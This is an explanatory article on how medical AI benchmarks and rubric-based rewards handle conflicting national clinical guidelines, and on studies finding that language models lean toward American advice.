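Dey and colleagues call their work preliminary. They don't report how many of the 244 answers lost points for regional reasons, and many criteria required much longer answers than the chatbot is designed to give. Both reviewers are co-authors, and the charity behind the chatbot helped to check their conclusions. The study is good evidence that HealthBench sometimes penalises answers that suit their users, but it can't show how often.

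### A rubric that contradicts itself

Contradictory criteria do not always come from different guidelines. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric for a breastfeeding woman with postnatal depression who takes 50 mg of sertraline a day. She asks when to take it so that she feels less groggy. Three of the 21 criteria concern changes to her doses:

| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
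| Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if tiredness builds up | +7 |
| Recommends skipping, splitting or alternating doses without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first | −10 |
| Suggests that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first | −8 |

The researchers say this rubric gives both +7 and −10 for stopping a medicine, but its criteria are about skipping or splitting doses. An answer that tells the patient to skip a dose when she is tired, without mentioning her psychiatrist, earns 7 points and loses 10, a net −3, as in the invented mammogram rubric. An answer that also tells her to ask her psychiatrist first scores 7, or −1 if the grader takes this to mean she must always see someone. Leaving the subject out scores 0, which is safer unless the model can predict how the grader will read the advice to ask her psychiatrist.

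The researchers attribute the contradiction to merging several doctors' criteria without reconciling them. Nothing suggests that the doctors were following different countries' guidelines. The Japanese reviewers decided that skipping doses on her own was dangerous and changed the +7 to −10.

The same rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine during breastfeeding. Here the reviewers could keep both ideas by adding a limit, so the revised criteria accept about 200–300 mg a day and penalise advice to exceed a suitable amount.

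About a third of the 67 problems that reviewers flagged came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points from answers that told a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions, apparently because someone had entered the wrong sign. Fixing errors like this accounts for some of the verdicts that flipped between the two Japanese versions. But the researchers classed 335 criteria as adapted to Japan and only 58 as generally improved.

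### Criteria that leave the choice to the grader

A reviewer can find a criterion that contains the blood pressure threshold 130/80 and ask whose guideline it comes from. This is harder when the criterion doesn't mention guidelines or mentions them without naming one.

Yang and colleagues produced their 29 reusable criteria by grouping HealthBench criteria with similar meanings and writing one general version for each group. For example, they told the people checking the groups to count "sputum culture and urine antigen testing", recommended for one particular patient, as a match for "the appropriate tests and imaging for the patient's condition". Generalising lets a developer reuse the criterion for other patients, but it would also replace "130/80" or "every two years from 40" with a word like "appropriate".

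Besides the criterion about "the latest clinical guidelines", at least two of the 29 criteria depend on an unspecified guideline. One requires the correct diagnosis "based on latest clinical guidelines and evidence", and the other requires an "appropriate preventative and screening recommendation". Before grading, a model picks the criteria relevant to the conversation, about 11 or 12 on average.

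For the 42-year-old who asks about a mammogram, the model would probably pick both the general guideline criterion and the screening one. A grader that applied the USPSTF's advice would pass "have one every two years from now" on both, while one that applied the British programme's advice would fail it on both. If the model picked 12 criteria, these two would account for a sixth of the maximum reward. The developer could not tell from the rubric which answer the training favoured, because that would depend on which country's advice the grading model tends to follow. Replacing the grader with a newer model could change the favoured answer even if nobody edited the criteria.

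Some of HealthBench's own criteria are even more open. "The response has no factually incorrect information" appears in eight of the 79 consultations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, and one of their reviewers considered it impossible to judge. Such wording leaves room for disagreement. *Position* examines 5,105 cases in which two doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each judged whether a HealthBench answer was factually accurate. The two doctors disagreed in 1,258 cases, about a quarter, and GPT-4.1 judged the answer accurate in 1,050 of those. National guidelines may explain only a few of these disagreements, but a doctor from Ohio and one from Leeds could easily disagree about whether an answer on a blood pressure of 134/84 is accurate.

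A benchmark can also name several guideline bodies without choosing between them. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tests models on 47 questions about women's health and grades every answer on the same 23 criteria. An answer can earn up to four points for "guideline alignment" and up to three for grounding its advice in guidelines or citations. The instructions to the models list six bodies to cite "where applicable": WHO, NICE, the USPSTF and three American specialist societies (for obstetrics and gynaecology, reproductive medicine, and thyroid disease).

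The instructions also tell the models not to ask clarifying questions, so a model can't find out where the woman lives. One of the 47 questions is about the ages and intervals for cervical screening, which differ between the USPSTF and England. A model could mention both starting ages, but the wording of "guideline alignment" doesn't indicate whether that would score higher or lower than giving one.

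WHBench's grader gets more reference material than Health-SCORE's. It is given four to six answers from clinicians and a checklist for each question, which may determine which guideline it follows. In that case, whoever wrote those answers and checklists chose the guideline, and a reader of the 23 criteria would not see that choice.

Maurya and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade the answers independently. The models agreed 72.6% of the time on the criterion about guidelines and citations. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.448. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as grounding an answer in a guideline, rather than which guideline to use. Still, a reward that relied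 on this criterion would vary considerably with the choice of grader.

### Criteria written for one country

Zheng and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by writing ClinConsensus for China alone. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and the physicians who wrote them could consult a list of 73 general points. One of these ranks the guidelines that an answer should use:

1. Chinese guidelines
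2. East Asian guidelines
3. Pan-Asian guidelines
4. Guidelines mainly for European, American or Asian populations
5. Guidelines for all populations

An answer that relies on a lower-ranked source should explain why and state the limits of applying it. WHO's worldwide advice would presumably rank last, although many countries with few guidelines of their own would rank it near the top.

Other points on the list cover the local differences that caused trouble in Japan and India. Answers should not recommend drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. They should direct patients to the right level of the Chinese hospital system and, in an emergency, use language as urgent as "call 120". A rubric writer who follows the list knows which threshold, drug and phone number to put in a criterion. According to the published descriptions of the two benchmarks, HealthBench's writers had no comparable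 ranking.

Some criteria may not follow a Chinese guideline, because physicians used the list for general reference when they wrote the criteria for each case. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many criteria are based on Chinese guidelines and how many on foreign ones. The ranking also doesn't determine which guideline to follow when two Chinese guidelines disagree, as the three American bodies do on mammograms.

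ClinConsensus limits the damage from any one mistaken criterion by weighting all 30 equally and deducting nothing for errors. An answer that uses a foreign threshold loses one point out of 30 for each criterion it fails, whereas the correct British answer lost more than a full score under the invented American mammogram rubric. However, the benchmark's main score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria, so an answer that would otherwise have met exactly ten gets nothing if one of them is based on the wrong country's guidelines.

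Because the criteria are so specific to China, they would suit few patients elsewhere. A man in Singapore might ask in Chinese about chest pain and be correctly told to call 995, Singapore's ambulance number. That answer would fail a criterion that required 120, China's number, just as Japan's 119 failed the Brazilian criterion.

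## Do today's models favour one country's guidelines?

A rubric that assumes the wrong country would do less harm if models already reliably gave each patient the local answer. Two studies published in 2026 found that models lean towards American advice, even when the question names another country or its guideline. Two less direct studies tested what models know of each country's guidelines and whether a patient's language changes the advice.

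### The same patient in two countries

The largest test comes from Google Research. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients, has separate US and international editions of some articles. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 82 such pairs of articles to build their 731 pairs of cases. Google's model Gemini 3.8 Flash did the work in three steps:

1. It listed differences that would change what a doctor does, such as a diagnostic threshold, a first-choice drug, a maximum dose or a reason to operate. It ignored differences in spelling, drug names and units.
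2. In a separate check against both articles, it kept only the differences that were real, that would lead to a different decision, and that it rated at least 4 out of 5 for confidence.
3. It invented a patient for whom the difference is decisive, for example with a risk score between the two thresholds. One version of the case placed the patient in the United States and the other in a country such as the United Kingdom. Each version had its own reference answer, which included the other edition's advice as something to avoid.

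Seven Gemini models answered every case five times. The prompt always stated the country, so a missing location cannot explain why a model gave American advice for a British patient. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each answer with the reference answer and graded it from 1 (a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose) to 4 (acceptable). Only a 4 counted as following the guideline. The percentages in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the averages and changes that the study reports.

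| What the models had | US cases | International cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the country | 69% | 58% | 11.1 |
| Web search as well | 69% | 62% | 6.5 |
| The matching edition of the article | 82% | 77% | 5.4 |

All seven models did better on the US cases. A gap of 11.1 points means about 81 more failures on the 731 international cases than on the matching US cases. But the models also failed about three in ten US cases, so most of their failures on international cases probably have little to do with the country.

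Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points and left the US score almost unchanged, probably because the models had already learned the American advice better. The model wrote all its searches at once and received the top two Google results for each. Some of those results were out of date or American, which may be why search helped much less on international cases than supplying the matching article, which added 18.9 points.

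Giving the models the wrong region's article lowered their scores sharply on both kinds of case, to below their scores with no article. The models therefore tend to follow whatever guideline they are given. That is useful when a hospital supplies its own guideline, but if a search tool returned an American article to a doctor in Leeds, the model's answer could be worse than it would have been without the search.

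Bergamaschi and colleagues describe AI-generated plans that mentioned NHS pathways, a 999 ambulance and Hartmann's solution (a drip fluid common in Britain) but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A patient could easily assume from the vocabulary that the advice was British too.

It is unclear how much of the 11.1-point gap reflects a preference for American advice. A gap of 5.4 points remained even when the models had the right article, so some of the international recommendations may be harder to apply. For example, both cases in a pair describe the same patient, but the American rule on statins in diabetes depends only on her age and diagnosis, while the English one also requires a risk score. The international articles also draw on guidelines from several countries, including the United States, which could make the relevant rule harder to find. Or the models may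 still favour American advice to some extent even when given the right article. The researchers do not report how many of the failed international answers gave the American recommendation rather than some other wrong answer.

The automated grader is another source of doubt. It agreed with doctors on 178 of 200 treatment plans, but all 200 came from the US editions, and nobody has checked it against doctors on the regional cases. The 89% agreement is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 plans and the doctors saw an earlier version's rating before giving their own. The final grader passed 13 of the 42 plans that doctors marked down. If it is slightly more lenient towards one country's answers, it could widen or narrow the gap by several points.

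The study's coverage is narrow, too. One publisher wrote both editions, and they mostly reflect wealthy health systems, so the results are weak evidence about a clinic in Uganda without strep tests. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The researchers tested only Google's Flash and Flash Lite models, not its larger models or other developers' models.

### Telling the model which guideline to follow

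A smaller study, *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026), used human graders and models from three countries. It included 30 cases about scans of the brain and nervous system. In each one, an American guideline conflicted with a French, British, Canadian or European one over whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or how. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French practice favours an early MRI, which shows more about the cause.

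The researchers first described the patient without naming a guideline. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers asked in French, the models still gave it in 24 to 26 cases.

They then named the guideline to follow. Each model answered every case twice, once under the American guideline and once under the other. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30, first under the American guidelines and then under the others.

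| Model | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with the full text attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 and 9 | 24 and 15 | 28 and 26 |
| o3 | 23 and 11 | 27 and 24 | 30 and 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 and 9 | 25 and 19 | 28 and 24 |

When given only the guideline's name, the models were right on 77–87% of the American questions and 30–37% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the default seen in the first test. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual answer would have got 27 American questions right and at most three of the others. Naming a non-American guideline therefore helped, but the models still got only nine to 11 of those questions right.

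The two sets of guidelines may also differ in difficulty. Bazerbachi and colleagues chose cases where guidelines conflict, but did not match the two sides for familiarity or complexity. An American guideline that English-language textbooks often quote is easier to recall than one a French society has published only in French. One side of a conflict may be a simple choice between CT and MRI, while the other depends on a detail of timing.

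With the full text of the guidelines attached, the gap shrank to between 7 and 13 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 30 cases. The non-American guidelines therefore don't seem much harder to apply once a model can read them, and the models probably struggled mainly to recall them. However, the researchers ran the first tests through the companies' programming interfaces and the later ones on their public websites, which may use different settings. They also say accuracy with the full text was above 90% for all three models, but their own figures are 95% for o3, 90% for DeepSeek and 87% for Mistral.

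Training a model for medicine did not remove the lean towards American guidelines. Google's MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model released in January 2026, gave the American answer in 19 of the 30 cases and the other guideline's answer in none. The remaining 11 answers were wrong under both. When told to follow a non-American guideline, it was right once in 30 attempts. MedGemma is far smaller than the other three models, so some of this result is due to its general weakness.

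The researchers used the three main models in March and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The Google study suggests that newer models still favour American advice, but 27 out of 30 is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

### Guidelines from nine countries and regions

CPGBench, introduced in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers far more guidelines. It draws on 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions, WHO and a European society for digestive disorders. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from them, and DeepSeek R1 wrote a conversation between a doctor and a patient around each one.

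Eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, then did three things. They picked out the recommendation in the conversation, named the guideline it came from, and wrote the doctor's next reply after the researchers had removed the original. GPT-4o judged the results:

| Task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out the recommendation | 71% | 90% |
| Names the guideline | 4% | 30% |
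| Gives the recommended advice in its own reply | 22% | 63% |

The models' ability to pick out recommendations did not depend much on the country. Every model found more than half of the recommendations from each source. The rate typically varied between sources by about 3 points for DeepSeek R1 and 8 points for Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Country mattered more when models had to name guidelines. Most were best at naming those from the United Kingdom, the United States and WHO. This looks more like familiarity with large publishers than a preference for the United States. Four of the eight models could not name any guideline from the European digestive society.

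For most sources, GPT-5 named more guidelines than DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models, but the three Chinese models named more of those from mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have optimised their models more for these guidelines. Training on more Chinese text could also explain the result. The reported advantage is in naming guidelines, which doesn't show that DeepSeek would give a patient in Shanghai more suitable advice than GPT-5 would.

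CPGBench is also a poor test of which country's guideline a model follows when guidelines conflict, because Tan and colleagues did not specifically select conflicting recommendations. If American and British guidelines agree that a patient needs a blood test, a model that relies only on the American one still gets credit for the British recommendation. The sources also cover different subjects. Preventive medicine, where models followed recommendations most often, accounts for 45% of WHO's recommendations but about 10% of the whole collection. A source could therefore score higher because of the subjects it covers rather than its country.

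### When the patient's language changes the advice

The French radiology questions got mostly American answers, but language can matter a lot for other kinds of advice. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same 38-year-old patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient had two weeks of headache with worsening vision and morning nausea, which could be fairly harmless or a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull. The model could recommend an emergency department, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying the patient was in the United States.

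| Language | Sent to emergency, no location | Sent to emergency, located in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the illness's severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language, so it apparently understood the symptoms. When it translated the Japanese description into English and then assessed the translation, it recommended the emergency department 37% of the time. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%, and Mumbai lowered it to zero.

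Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits, such as, in Japan, seeing a clinic doctor first. That would suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo, but the model might tell a Hindi speaker in San Francisco to make an appointment when it would sometimes send an English-speaking neighbour to hospital.

The location tests support part of this explanation, but language must also affect the advice in some way other than as a clue to location. Even when the location was stated, the six rates ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If language were only a clue to location, the rates should have been similar. The cause may be small differences in how each version describes the symptoms, since no native-speaking clinicians checked the versions.

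The experiment used one model and one set of symptoms. Wong did not ask doctors in each country what they would advise, so the results show that the advice changed but not which version was right. When no location was given, the model seems to have treated English speakers much like Americans but some other patients quite differently, so the results also do not show a simple preference for American practice.

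A rubric-based reward can teach a model to use such clues, as in the earlier example of a patient who writes "mum". A developer who tested only in English would not notice that the advice changes for patients who write in Hindi.

### Where could the lean come from?

The most obvious source of such a preference is the text that models learn from before any reward-based training. Bazerbachi and colleagues say an imbalance in this text is "almost certainly" the main cause. They note that about 93% of the text used to train an earlier GPT model was in English, and that American sources dominate medical writing in English. Even other countries' guidelines rely heavily on American research. They cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which 30.6% of the citations were to American papers and no other country's share reached 15%.

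The French and Chinese models' results fit this explanation, since American companies did not train those models. The results don't prove it, because developers elsewhere may also use American benchmarks or train on answers from American models.

Studies outside medicine have also found a preference for American answers. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that, on average, 17.5% of all model responses gave the correct local answer but needlessly added American norms. When a question had valid answers for several places, models also tended to choose the American one. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that assistants favoured American brands and places, though DeepSeek did so less than GPT and Gemini models, and attributed this mainly to training text. Medical rubrics can hardly explain a preference for American cities in travel advice, so at least some of the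 preference is probably not specific to medicine.

Timing also suggests that medical rubrics did not start the imbalance. Bazerbachi and colleagues tested Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 in March 2025, about two months before OpenAI published HealthBench. Mistral and DeepSeek could have used private rubrics earlier, and they certainly could have used human ratings. Bazerbachi and colleagues argue that raters who judge answers by American guidelines make the imbalance worse, but they did not measure this.

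A reward could still strengthen a preference for one country's guidelines that began in the training text, or fail to correct it. Suppose a model gives the American answer to a user in Leeds 90% of the time, and the training program samples answers in groups of eight. All eight will be American in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸), and a correct British criterion has no effect on those groups because every answer fails it equally. The remaining groups can still correct the model. But if the model starts at 98%, about 85% of groups contain no British answer, and learning is much slower. If the rubric is American, training makes the few British answers even rarer.

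None of the four medical studies compares the same model before and after rubric training, so none can isolate the effect of the reward. Supplying a guideline improves the answers, but it would do so whether a model had never learned the British threshold or had learned from a rubric not to use it. A developer could distinguish these explanations by testing saved versions of one model from before and after its rubric training. The BMJ licence prevents Bergamaschi and colleagues from releasing their cases, but they have published the instructions for generating similar ones.

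During training, a grader that favours American guidelines could reward answers that follow them when the criterion is vague, such as "the latest clinical guidelines". During testing, it could make a model seem to favour those guidelines more or less than it does. In the radiology study, a lean appeared even though two neuroradiologists judged the answers instead of an automated grader. They agreed 93% of the time.

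A biased grader could have made the 11.1-point gap in the Google study too large or too small. It might have marked down correct British plans because they were unfamiliar, which would widen the gap. But the grading scale also gives full marks to an "alternative but clinically appropriate choice", so the grader might have passed American plans for British patients, which would narrow it. Doctors from both countries could check for this bias by regrading a few hundred of the regional answers without seeing the grader's scores.

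## Should a reward follow one guideline, and whose?

A developer who wants to correct a model's lean towards American advice must first decide which guideline the criteria should follow. The developer could use one body's guideline for everyone, the guideline used where each patient lives, or whichever recommendation has the best evidence. A more radical option is to set guidelines aside and reward whatever has worked for real patients.

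Some arguments for these rules are about *accuracy* (which answers do patients the most good), and others are about *legitimacy* (who is entitled to decide for a population). Evidence can help determine accuracy, but a question of values, such as how much a health service should pay for an extra year of life, must be answered by someone entitled to decide.

### One body for everyone

If every criterion follows the same guideline body, criteria conflict only when that body contradicts itself. Reviewers have one set of documents to check, and two people who ask the same question get the same answer. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, note that NICE was founded in 1999 for the sake of consistency, to "end rationing of treatment by postcode".

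One system answers questions from NICE guidelines alone. It splits 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages, finds the ones closest to the question and has a language model answer from them. In 7,901 test searches, the right passage was among the top ten results 99.1% of the time. Another test used 70 questions to measure *faithfulness*, which is how far the source text supports the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with the passages and about 35% without them.

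This result is impressive for a doctor in Leeds. But the same system could tell a woman in Ohio with a blood pressure of 134/84 that she does not have hypertension, and her own doctor would disagree. The answer would score just as high for faithfulness, because faithfulness measures whether NICE supports the answer.

The usual reply is to tell users which body the system follows and offer it only where that body's advice applies. That works for Lewis and colleagues, whose system is for British clinicians, but not for a general chatbot with users in every country or a developer abroad who trains on a British test set. *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025) offers such a set to anyone, with patient scenarios and recommendations drawn from NICE.

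When a test case draws on two sources, someone still has to decide which prevails if they differ. Google's *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) paired each test case with one NICE guideline and one article from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who built their regional cases from BMJ Best Practice, acknowledge that it is "a single editorial source" and may differ from national guidelines and local practice.

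### The guideline where the patient lives

Patients have to act on advice through their own health system. A 42-year-old in Leeds who follows the American advice on mammograms would probably have to pay for them herself, and a clinic may not stock the drug that another country's guideline recommends first. Local panels also know which bacteria are common in their area and how many children get rheumatic fever, so their advice is often both more accurate for local patients and easier to follow.

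In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to Kenya's dispensaries and health centres. They digitised the national guidelines and split them into searchable passages. A small Google model used the passages to write patient scenarios and multiple-choice questions with explained answers, in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians revised the material, and experts reviewed it blind. The finished set has thousands of questions with answers based on Kenya's guidelines. In early tests, models did considerably worse on these local scenarios.

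Even in Kenya, though, there may be no single local guideline. *Beyond the Benchmark*, by Qhala, the Nairobi company that helped build the question set, cites a study that found front-line health workers using more than 90 different guidelines. It's also harder to argue there that an answer should match what the patient's doctor will do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, cites research suggesting that health workers often don't follow the national guidelines.

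Following the local guideline doesn't guarantee safe advice. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI assistant in 2024. The assistant's advice on managing the illness matched local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%), but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%, or about 115. Because the management advice departed from the guidelines in only 14 records, at least 100 records contained a harmful recommendation even though the management advice matched the guidelines.

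These are good reasons to add safety criteria to a rubric and a fallback for questions that local guidelines don't cover, but not to grade answers for Kenyan clinics by an American guideline, which would have the same gaps and fit those clinics less well. A more serious problem is that many people never say where they live. The developer can't apply the local guideline in those cases, and needs either a default or a model that asks users where they are.

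### WHO as the default

WHO looks like the natural default. It belongs to no single country and uses GRADE to rate its evidence. For a village clinic in Uganda without strep tests, its advice on sore throats was also the best available. But on disputed questions its advice often agrees with one country and contradicts another:

| Question | WHO's advice | Problem with using it as the default |
|---|---|---|
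| Is 134/84 hypertension? | No, it starts at 140/90 | Wrong for an American patient |
| Should a woman of 42 have a mammogram? | Only in a closely monitored programme | Close to British advice, contrary to the USPSTF's |
| Does a child with a positive strep test need antibiotics? | Yes in the 2024 guideline, not always in the AWaRe book | Two WHO documents differ |
| Does graded exercise help in ME/CFS? | No treatment guideline | No answer |

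WHO also expects health ministries to adapt its advice. Its list of first-choice drugs for a bladder infection is useful to a ministry that will choose among them based on local resistance and supply, but a chatbot that gives the list directly to a patient skips that step.

WHO advice therefore works better as a fallback for countries without their own guideline than as the default for everyone whose location is unknown. Many people who write to a chatbot in English without naming a country live somewhere that has its own guideline, which may differ from WHO's.

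### The strongest evidence

A third rule gives the most points to the best-supported recommendation, whoever issued it. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench relies on expert opinion and so "risks codifying regional biases". They propose tying rewards to guidelines that carry GRADE ratings and a version number. Their plan has three main parts:

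1. Link each criterion to the guideline it comes from.
2. Give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence.
3. Let the patient's context override the result where the general recommendation does not fit.

For the woman in Ohio, a linked criterion might be "recommends a mammogram every two years", stored with its source (the USPSTF's 2024 statement), population (American women aged 40 to 74 at average risk) and certainty (moderate). When the USPSTF changed its recommendation for women in their forties in 2024, a developer with such records could have found outdated advice by searching for every criterion linked to the 2016 version.

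The proposal is a roadmap, but other teams have built parts of what it describes. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes criteria from a guideline and a fixed set of related documents. For each question, the program searches by patient group, treatment, alternative and outcome. It then weighs the evidence with a GRADE-style method, drafts an answer and extracts criteria with citations. The team, from a Beijing hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, produced 92 questions about lung cancer with 1,691 criteria.

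GAPS centres on a guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Readers can see this immediately, which is an advantage over HealthBench. But the Beijing team can't determine from the citations whether a Chinese guideline would suit its patients better.

Med Evidence Bench, the Chinese benchmark described in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, adds a check on whether the evidence fits the patient. It has 6,411 criteria, and each one that makes a medical claim links to the exact passage in a particular version of a source. A program labels each criterion as verified, insufficiently supported or mismatched to the case, and physicians review the labels. This check could catch a threshold from an American guideline in a rubric for a patient in Leeds, if the reviewers treat the country as part of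 the case.

Results from the same benchmark suggest that models need practice at this kind of reasoning. All ten models answered at least 97.5% of the questions about guideline content correctly, but when given a patient's laboratory report, they earned on average only 16.5% of the points for stating the rule that applied and naming a source. Such answers are also hard for people to judge, as three physicians who graded a sample agreed least on the criteria about applying evidence to the patient, with Cohen's κ between 0.48 and 0.69.

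**When weak evidence supports vital advice.** Weighting by certainty can also bury the most important advice in a rubric. WHO strongly recommends penicillin for a child with probable strep where rheumatic fever is common, although the evidence has very low certainty. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for starting penicillin and 3 for suggesting paracetamol, then multiplies each by an invented weight of 0.2 for very low certainty and 1.0 for high certainty:

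$$\text{penicillin: } 10 \times 0.2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{paracetamol: } 3 \times 1.0 = 3$$

An answer that offers only paracetamol now scores higher than one that offers only penicillin, even though leaving out the penicillin could result in damage to the child's heart. An override for high-risk places would correct the score, but somebody would have to decide when it applies, which brings back much of the judgement that the evidence ratings were supposed to replace.

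The rule also can't settle disputes about values, such as the one over when to start mammograms, because two panels that differ only in how they weigh the evidence would give it the same GRADE rating.

The evidence rule is more useful as a check on local guidelines. The Spanish recommendation of one dose of fosfomycin for bladder infections looks weak after a large Spanish trial, so a developer could reasonably stop penalising answers that suggest five days of nitrofurantoin instead.

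### Patients' outcomes instead of guidelines

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid propose that developers rely much less on guidelines and more on what happened to patients after treatment. They would train models mainly on long-term patient records and test whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. They argue that a model that learns only to agree with guideline panels will struggle to do better than the panels. They would also like medical AI to help write guidelines.

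One of their examples is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, a heart drug. She was taking furosemide to drain the fluid, and potassium because the furosemide lowered her levels. She often missed her tablets. OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, gave what it called "guideline-directed" advice, including a higher dose of furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. Her own doctor had replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and added nothing else, and both her heart condition and the swelling improved.

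A criterion such as "increases furosemide to treat the fluid" would have penalised the plan that worked. This is a single case, chosen to make the point, but guidelines have trouble with problems caused by earlier prescriptions because they usually start from the diagnosis.

Data for an outcome-based reward are still scarce. Kaul and Khurshid found that only 16 of 4,609 published clinical evaluations of language models were reusable tests of treatment based on real outcomes. They point to new sources such as CRITICAL, a free set of records from about 400,000 intensive-care patients, but these records would provide little evidence about treating a sore throat.

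Outcomes are also a weak signal, even in a large study. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Kenyan clinical officers, who do much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Expert reviewers judged treatment plans to be more appropriate in the group with the assistant (odds ratio 1.71). Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the assistant (odds ratio 0.77), but the uncertainty ranged from 0.55, a large benefit, to 1.08, a slight harm.

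If a trial this size can't show whether a whole AI system helps, it has little chance of showing which of two guidelines works better. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Breast screening trials take even longer, and the British trial of mammograms from age 40 took more than 20 years to produce its final results.

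Supporters of outcome data could draw the opposite lesson from the Kenyan trial. Experts thought the treatment plans had improved, but patients did not clearly do better, so expert ratings may be a poor guide to health. The results are also consistent with a real benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

Patient records can also make a good treatment look harmful, because doctors give stronger treatment to sicker people. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Kaul and Khurshid would use them for testing. But even with perfect outcome data, a developer who counts strokes and bleeds would have to decide how many bleeds equal a stroke, because a reward is one number. Guideline panels at least make that decision as part of a published process, whereas under an outcome-based reward, whoever writes the training code would make it.

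Kaul and Khurshid propose a gradual shift, perhaps over years. They answer the objection that any usable medical AI must agree with guidelines by arguing that AI should help to resolve medicine's controversies, "not just propagate them". That is a sensible aim for research, but it offers little help to a developer who has to score an answer about mammograms now.

### What legal weight do guidelines carry?

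Guidelines generally don't bind doctors. Kaul and Khurshid cite the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence American courts. Under its recent restatement of medical negligence, following a guideline may help clear a doctor of malpractice, but departing from one is not malpractice in itself. A rubric criterion that treats every departure as an error is therefore stricter than the law. Kaul and Khurshid also worry that this one-sided protection encourages answers that are "merely defensible rather than accurate".

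Guidance has more legal force over the organisations that pay for care. The health service in England must normally fund a treatment that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, which is separate from a clinical guideline. Lewis and colleagues used only clinical guidelines, so their system could answer a question about a new cancer drug without the appraisal that requires the health service to fund it. Most American private insurers must similarly cover services that the USPSTF grades A or B.

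This strengthens the case for using the local rule on some criteria. Whether a woman should have a mammogram at 42 is a matter of medical judgement, but whether her insurer must pay for it depends on the law where she lives, regardless of the evidence from other countries.

### One country, two vaccine schedules

A patient's country may not be enough to determine which guideline to follow when its own authorities disagree. In 1993 the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for US pediatricians, pledged to keep a single childhood vaccine schedule. The agreement broke down after June 2025, when health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

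In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11, according to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care. That month the AAP published its own schedule, in which it explicitly declined to endorse the CDC's, according to Drug Topics (2026). Sean O'Leary, who chairs the AAP's infectious diseases committee, said that for now doctors had to "ignore everything about vaccines" from the federal government.

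A federal judge in Boston then ruled in March that the CDC's changes had not followed proper administrative procedures. The recommendations from before June 2025 therefore remain in place, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations*. The judge also blocked Kennedy's appointments to the committee.

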